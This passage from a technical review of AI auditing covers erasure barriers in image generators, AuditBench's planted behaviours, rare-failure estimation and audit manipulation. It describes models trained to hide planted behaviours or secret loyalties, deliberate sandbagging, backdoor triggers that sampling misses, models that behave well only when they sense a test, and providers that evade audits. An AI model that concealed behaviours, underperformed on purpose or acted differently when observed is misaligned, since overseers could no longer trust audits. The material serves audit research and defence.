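Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to measure what remains with a single number, the barrier. In theory it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the erased model draws the concept:

barrier = −log P(concept appears)

A model that produces the concept in half of its images has a barrier of 0.7, and one that produces it once in a million images has a barrier of 13.8. Zhu estimates the barrier by pushing the denoising process towards the concept and finding the smallest total push that makes it appear. Two different detectors must agree that the concept has appeared, which makes it harder for the search to exploit a flaw in one of them. This "least-action" audit needs gradients through the entire generator, and it needs examples of the concept to set up the detectors. It doesn't change the weights or search for adversarial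 prompts.

To check the estimates, Zhu generated a separate set of 1,500 images for each of 18 pairs of concept and erasure method, and counted how often the concept leaked through. Detectors that had played no part in the audit did the counting. Pairs with higher barriers tended to leak less, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). These are the results for nudity, with prompts that asked for it explicitly:

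| Erasure method | Estimated barrier | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, which steers the sampler and leaves the weights alone | near 0 | 85.5% |
| UCE, a direct edit of the cross-attention weights | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD, which fine-tunes the model | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE, a series of direct edits | 224.5 | 1.4% |

The barrier ranks erasure methods correctly within a concept, but its absolute size means little. A barrier of 224.5 would correspond to a probability below 10⁻⁹⁷, yet nudity appeared in one image in 70. Some barriers also fell by roughly half when Zhu gave the optimiser more steps. Zhu therefore makes claims only about the rankings. These are most reliable within one concept, where the method with the higher barrier leaked less in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these were easy because they involved SLD, which hardly erases anything, but the ranking was also correct in the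 other seven. Rankings are less reliable across concepts. One model from which gas pumps had supposedly been erased had a barrier of 286 but still generated them 26% of the time. An auditor can use the barrier to choose between two erasure methods for the same concept, but not to set a pass mark.

Counting leaks in 1,500 images gives the leak rate directly and takes only black-box access, but the result depends more on the auditor's choice of prompts than the barrier does. On a standard benchmark of less explicit prompts, SLD let nudity through in only 14.1% of images, so an auditor who used only that benchmark would have judged it much safer than its near-zero barrier suggests. The same gradients may eventually help to estimate the rates of leaks that are too rare to count. On a small artificial model with known probabilities, Zhu's method estimated a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ for an event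 that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Nobody has yet shown this on a full image generator.

Internal access also helps with repair. Zhu used the routes the audit had found, together with leaked images, to decide what else to remove from each model. In the UCE model, this reduced nudity from 16.2% of images to none of 1,500. Removing the same number of random directions did nearly as well, reducing it to 1.4%. In a RECE model that still generated churches, however, the targeted repair lowered the rate from 7.1% to 2.1%, while random removal raised it to 8.8%. These results support Casper and colleagues' argument that internal access helps developers fix what an audit finds.

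The barrier still has to be considered together with the results of prompt attacks, because Zhu reports that a text attack could make some models with high barriers generate the concept.

### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods for language models by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

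The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Each tool got 16 runs on every model, or 896 in all.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
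| Choosing the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools are all black-box, and each used a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and passed all the replies to the auditor. Without the helper, the same tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than plain chat. The five white-box tools had no helper, so the comparison mostly shows the value of trying many different prompts rather than the effect of access.

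White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions, but they made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. One of the better tools was an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in words. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't improve the audit. The auditing model sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same activations. None of the five white-box tools fine-tuned the target or compared it with the original model, two methods that were central to the image audits. The study is good evidence against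 assuming that access to activations will improve an audit, but it doesn't show how much an auditor could learn from them.

"Black-box" also covers different levels of access. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users send raw text outside the chat format or choose how a reply begins, so an outside auditor who can only chat would be closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%.

The best tool's success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but improved results only slightly on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had received the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Neither kind of access let this auditor reliably uncover the behaviour in the hardest targets.

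*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with a planted bias mentioned that bias in their written reasoning when they gave a biased answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits, which suggests that a black-box auditor does well when the model more or less writes down what it is doing. Otherwise, the auditor has to infer the bias from the pattern of answers.

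White-box work also takes time and suitable models for comparison. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The team didn't use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. It also didn't have the original model, and features from autoencoders trained on different models are generally not comparable. The researchers later found features that could have counted as weak evidence of underperformance, but remained largely divided on whether these features would have helped.

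### Access without handing over the weights

Developers worry that auditors will leak a model, and with it trade secrets or dangerous abilities. None of the audits described above requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its weights.

One way to do this is to run the auditor's program on the developer's servers through a research interface. For Zhu's audit, the program could return a barrier for each concept and keep every gradient on the server. For the sparse-autoencoder audit, the developer would have to load both the original and the erased model and return the pictures. In a related proposal, auditors write and debug their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real system.

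Deciding what the program may return is difficult. A layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a matrix of weights W, so anyone who sees both h and Wh for enough different inputs can solve for W. A layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 suitable examples, if the numbers are exact. Releasing a small part of the weights may be safer than releasing such activations. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on it. They consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

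Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines also reveals the tests to the developer, who could then prepare the model for them. Black-box audits share this weakness. Keeping the code confidential, or fixing the model version before the auditor submits anything, would reduce the risk.

Alternatively, auditors can work with the weights directly in a secure room at the developer's offices. There they can test an idea and adjust it based on the result faster than through an interface that reviews every request. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing provides examples of legal safeguards, including confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest. With these safeguards, they argue, auditors might pose no greater risk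 of leaks than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

### Access in law and in practice

A law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily give outsiders access to the model. Cen and Alur's 2024 survey lists seven laws and bills that require audits or assessments of automated systems. Four, including the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, leave the work mainly to the organisation that runs the system. Under the EU's AI Act, either the provider or an outside body assesses a high-risk system, depending on which technical standards exist. Only the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's law on hiring tools always require an independent auditor.

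Even New York's law requires less access than Cen and Alur consider the minimum. It mandates a yearly bias audit, and the city's rules require the auditor to use records of the tool's past decisions. The auditor may use test data, such as made-up applications, only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An auditor could therefore complete the audit without querying the tool, and doesn't have to search for failures. California's act requires some businesses to conduct yearly cybersecurity audits and submit regular risk assessments, but it specifies that the section on risk assessments doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets.

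Where the law doesn't require access, developers decide whether to grant it, and Casper and colleagues argue that they have strong incentives to limit it. They mention that Google, lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. As far as they could tell in early 2024, the external audits that leading developers had voluntarily allowed involved black-box access and limited documentation.

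This seems to have changed slowly. Charnock and colleagues reported in 2026 that outside evaluators of the most capable models often still had only black-box access, and that some got less time than is appropriate under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The experiments on white-box auditing have relied on models whose weights anyone can download. Shi and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, as did Zhu, and the models in *AuditBench* come from the Llama and Qwen families.

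## What an audit can conclude when the search finds nothing

One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail, and the auditor can show others the input that caused it. If a search finds no failure, the model may have none of the kind sought, or the search may have missed one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can miss a behaviour by varying the wrong part of the input or getting stuck at a local optimum. What the auditor can conclude depends on how they chose the inputs and what they know about the model.

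### The bound from random samples

Suppose the auditor draws n inputs independently from the distribution the model will meet in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is about e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so np is about 3 and the bound is

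p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.03%. Over a billion uses on inputs from the same distribution, that bound still allows 300,000 failures. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million samples without a failure. A single failure among the n samples raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who repeats the test until it finds no failures can't use the zero-failure formula.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes that a model complies, 10,000 samples with no failures leave that presumption in place. If the developer has to prove that the failure rate is below one in a million, the test needs 300 times as many samples.

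### Why the bound fails for an evolutionary search

An auditor who has made 10,000 queries in an evolutionary search can't put n = 10,000 into the formula, which assumes independent draws. Most candidates in a search are altered copies of a few ancestors, and 10,000 variants of one face provide little evidence about other faces. The candidates also come from the wrong distribution, because the search moves toward higher scores.

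If the search's score rises near failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than one from random samples, because the search looked where failures were most likely. If the score doesn't rise near failures, selection can draw the queries away from them, and the result is then weaker than one from random samples. An auditor can't tell from the number of queries which has happened.

The auditor can still apply the bound to the independent parts of a search. If the first round tests 50 random faces and none fails, then with 95% confidence the failure rate for faces drawn that way is below 5.8%. Whole runs can also count as trials. If 300 independent restarts all end without a failure, then with the same confidence fewer than 1% of such runs would find one. This result doesn't bound the failure rate users will experience. To bound that rate, the auditor should set aside part of the query budget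 for random samples of ordinary inputs.

None of these bounds covers the worst case. If only one five-token sequence triggers a language model's backdoor, someone who knows the sequence can cause the failure every time, but random sampling will practically never hit it. The audit will then almost always find nothing, just as it would for a model without the backdoor.

### Certifying a region

An auditor who knows how fast the score can change can draw conclusions about inputs they never tried. The happy face scored −0.86, and a failure needs a score above zero. Suppose the score can change by at most twice the largest change in any number in the latent vector. Then no vector whose numbers are all within 0.43 of the happy face's can cause a failure, so the auditor has certified a cube with sides of 0.86 using a single query.

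Covering the range from −3 to 3 takes seven such queries for one latent number, 49 for two, and 7ᵈ for d. Eight numbers therefore need 5.8 million queries, and 100 need about 3 × 10⁸⁴, even if every query scores as well as the first. An auditor can use a grid to certify a road scene with a few settings, but not a typical latent space.

Queries alone can't establish the maximum rate either. The auditor can measure the steepest slope between the points they tried, but would miss a narrow spike between two of them. With the weights, the auditor can calculate an upper limit from how much each layer can stretch its input, but this limit is often so far above the real rate that the certified cubes are too small to be useful.

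A developer can also build in smoothness through randomised smoothing, in which the deployed system classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the classifier gives the same label to at least a share q of all possible noisy copies, no change to the image shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(q) can alter the system's answer. Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share q of a bell curve lies. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n bound gives q ≥ 0.9997, and with σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes of length up to 1.7. The auditor needs only labels, but has to repeat the test for every image. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, not to the classifier inside it.

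### Proofs from the weights

An auditor who has the classifier's weights can sometimes prove that no input in a region causes a failure. The simplest method, a form of formal verification, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each class's final score. If the lowest possible score for "happy" is above the highest possible score for every other emotion, the classifier outputs "happy" throughout the region. An auditor who also has the generator's weights can treat the generator and classifier as one network and verify a box of latent vectors.

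The ranges are often too wide to prove anything, because the method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same pixels, so they may never reach their extremes together. Exact tools split the problem into cases, for example by whether each neuron is on or off. With a thousand undecided neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, although good tools can rule out many at once.

The size of network these tools can handle depends on the region. The 2022 competition for verification tools included the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 tasks let only one pixel change. Proofs that allow small changes to every pixel have mostly involved much smaller networks, often ones trained to be easy to verify. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model used in AuditBench, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

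A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, which is hard to give for a harmful reply. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "YES". This definition is exact, but the proof would have to cover GPT-4 as well, and any code that GPT-4 wrongly approved would count as correct.

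### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

If a proof is not possible, the auditor may still be able to estimate a failure rate too low to measure by ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes research on such estimates as being at an early stage.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and Python code ending in a colon. For each kind, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion samples, then gave each method about 65,000 calls to the model. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

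Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a changed distribution that makes the token more common and then corrects for the change. An input that produces the token counts as a thousandth of a hit if it is 1,000 times as likely under the changed distribution. Both use gradients to choose that distribution. One treats each position in the input separately, while the other takes a random walk that can favour combinations of tokens.

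Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. It splits the activations from each sample into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the resulting estimate is only accurate if the two parts are independent.

The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared logarithmic errors into factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

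| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

An auditor would probably do worse. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, and an auditor wouldn't know those rates.

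Like evolutionary search, importance sampling only works if it can find an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A search that finds nothing therefore does not show that the probability is zero.

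Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same benchmark without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, while QLD's estimates were too high. Their own method works like an evolutionary search over activations. Each round discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so six rounds with 10% survival give one in a million. This method was less biased than QLD and had smaller errors on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

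### From single tokens to whole replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that graded the replies. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

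To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations so that it refuses less often, then reweight its replies as in importance sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

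Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 0.28. A tiny failure rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor can get a valid estimate even from evolutionary-style selection by keeping track of probabilities. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy promising ones and drop others. Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. The method might turn those two into 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It would reduce the other 98 to 50, which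 share the remaining 0.98. If five of the promising copies end in harmful replies and no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The average over many runs is correct however the auditor decides what looks promising, but a poor choice makes single runs unreliable.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a story prompt for which about one continuation in 80,000 was toxic. Selecting partial stories by a toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The best versions, which also used the model's activations, needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, but their estimates still varied between runs by more than the rate itself. The true rate is also uncertain, because it was estimated from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

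*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates average outputs from a network's weights, without sampling. So far, this beats sampling only for a simple type of network with random, untrained weights.

### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst query is to produce an unwanted behaviour when a model receives many more queries than the auditor tested. They estimate this probability, p, for each test query, then fit a trend to the ten highest values. The trend assumes that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

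Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of one in a million of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each of the next two tenfold increases also cuts it by a third, −ln p falls to 4.1, which gives a forecast p of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries. If the model returns token probabilities, an auditor could make this forecast without seeing any harmful replies.

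In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result of the worst query among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of every harmful reply. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

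### When the provider treats auditors differently

All these conclusions assume that the auditor tests the model that users get. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a provider that shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. If the auditor saves the model's answers and knows what kind of model to expect, those answers limit such a switch. For example, if a lender's rule is a single income threshold, an approval at £30,001 and a refusal at £29,999 place the threshold between those incomes, and the lender can't move it outside that range without contradicting one of the answers. A large neural network, however, could repeat every saved answer and still behave differently on other inputs. The paper treats practical robust auditing as an open question.

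*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies how to detect false answers during an audit. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 men in the audit set and 500 of 1,000 women. The lender makes the approval rates equal by reporting 100 of the refused women as approved. To catch this, the auditor defines a prior, the set of models they could reasonably expect to see, and checks whether any model in the set would give the reported answers. The set must include the lender's real model, or an honest lender will look dishonest.

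For example, the auditor may have records of which applicants repaid their loans and expect any competent model to be right at least 90% of the time. If the model's real accuracy is a and the auditor requires at least m on N audit cases, the lender can turn up to (a − m) × N correct answers into wrong ones without falling below the minimum. With 2,000 cases and a real accuracy of 93%, that is 60 answers, so changing 100 correct refusals would expose the lender. With a real accuracy of 96%, the limit is 120 and the same change would go unnoticed. A dishonest lender can therefore change more answers when its model is more accurate, unless the auditor raises the minimum. The lender can also change refusals that were wrong, which makes its answers more accurate.

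An evolutionary search is especially easy for a provider to recognise. It sends hundreds or thousands of queries, often in regular batches, and most are slight variants of earlier ones. A provider can compare the embedding of each new query with those of recent queries and flag any account with many close matches. Providers have a legitimate reason to do this, because attackers use the same kind of search, but blocking flagged accounts or giving them safer answers also invalidates the audit.

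To check whether the provider treats the auditor differently from customers, the auditor can generate new inputs and randomly send half through the audit account and half through ordinary customer accounts. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests it does. If the service always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can send each input through both accounts, using the ordinary account first so that the provider can't yet link the input to the audit. With 300 inputs, this comparison has a 95% chance of exposing a provider that changes 1% of the answers it gives the auditor.

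The model itself may also behave differently when tested. Wu and Hilton discuss a possible model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them. Sending queries from ordinary accounts does not help against such a model if the queries still look like a test.

### When the weights are not the deployed ones

An auditor with white-box access faces a similar problem, because the provider could hand over different weights from those it deploys.

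If the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the audit, the auditor can later check that the file hasn't changed. That doesn't prove that the provider's servers use the file. To test this, the auditor can run the supplied weights and compare the outputs with those of the public service. Token probabilities allow a precise comparison, while text alone may take many samples. Filters, hidden instructions and lower numerical precision can make the outputs differ even if the provider hasn't swapped the model.

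Two other checks can link the weights to the service more directly. Secure hardware can sign a record of the weights it has loaded, although the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the fingerprinted weights without revealing them, but generating the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

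For a search that found nothing, the report should give:

- the access: the model version, the dates, the accounts and exactly what each reply contained
- the generator: its training data, the part of its latent space that the search covered and any relevant inputs it can't produce
- the score: the formula and any model that graded the replies
- the query budget: every query, including those from trial runs and abandoned searches
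- the restarts: their number, their random seeds and the best score each one reached, since a run that ended at −0.02 came much closer to a failure than one that ended at −0.60
- the validity checks: how many high-scoring inputs people examined, and how many they rejected because the correct answer was unclear or had changed

The report should also include a positive control, which tests whether the search can find a planted failure. A developer can fine-tune a copy of the model to fail on specific inputs, such as tilted faces with glasses. An auditor with only black-box access can instead write a program that passes queries to the real model but changes the answer when a hidden condition holds. The person running the search shouldn't know what the planted failure is, and the search should use the same settings and budget as the real audit.

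Some of the planted failures should be hard to find. If the program lowers the probability of "happy" gradually as a face approaches the hidden condition, the search can follow that decline, but if the program changes only the final answer, the search has to hit the condition by chance. Since nobody knows which type a real failure would resemble, the auditor should plant several of each and report the results separately. If the search finds all 20 failures of one type, then with 95% confidence it misses fewer than 14% of failures like them.

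The control shows how much a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a failure. Suppose that before the audit there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain kind of failure. If the search would find such a failure 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47%.

An auditor could then report, for example, that 300 restarts of 250 queries each found no misclassified happy face, and that the same search found 16 of 20 planted failures. If 10,000 random happy faces from the same generator also produced no errors, the auditor could add that the failure rate on such faces is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.
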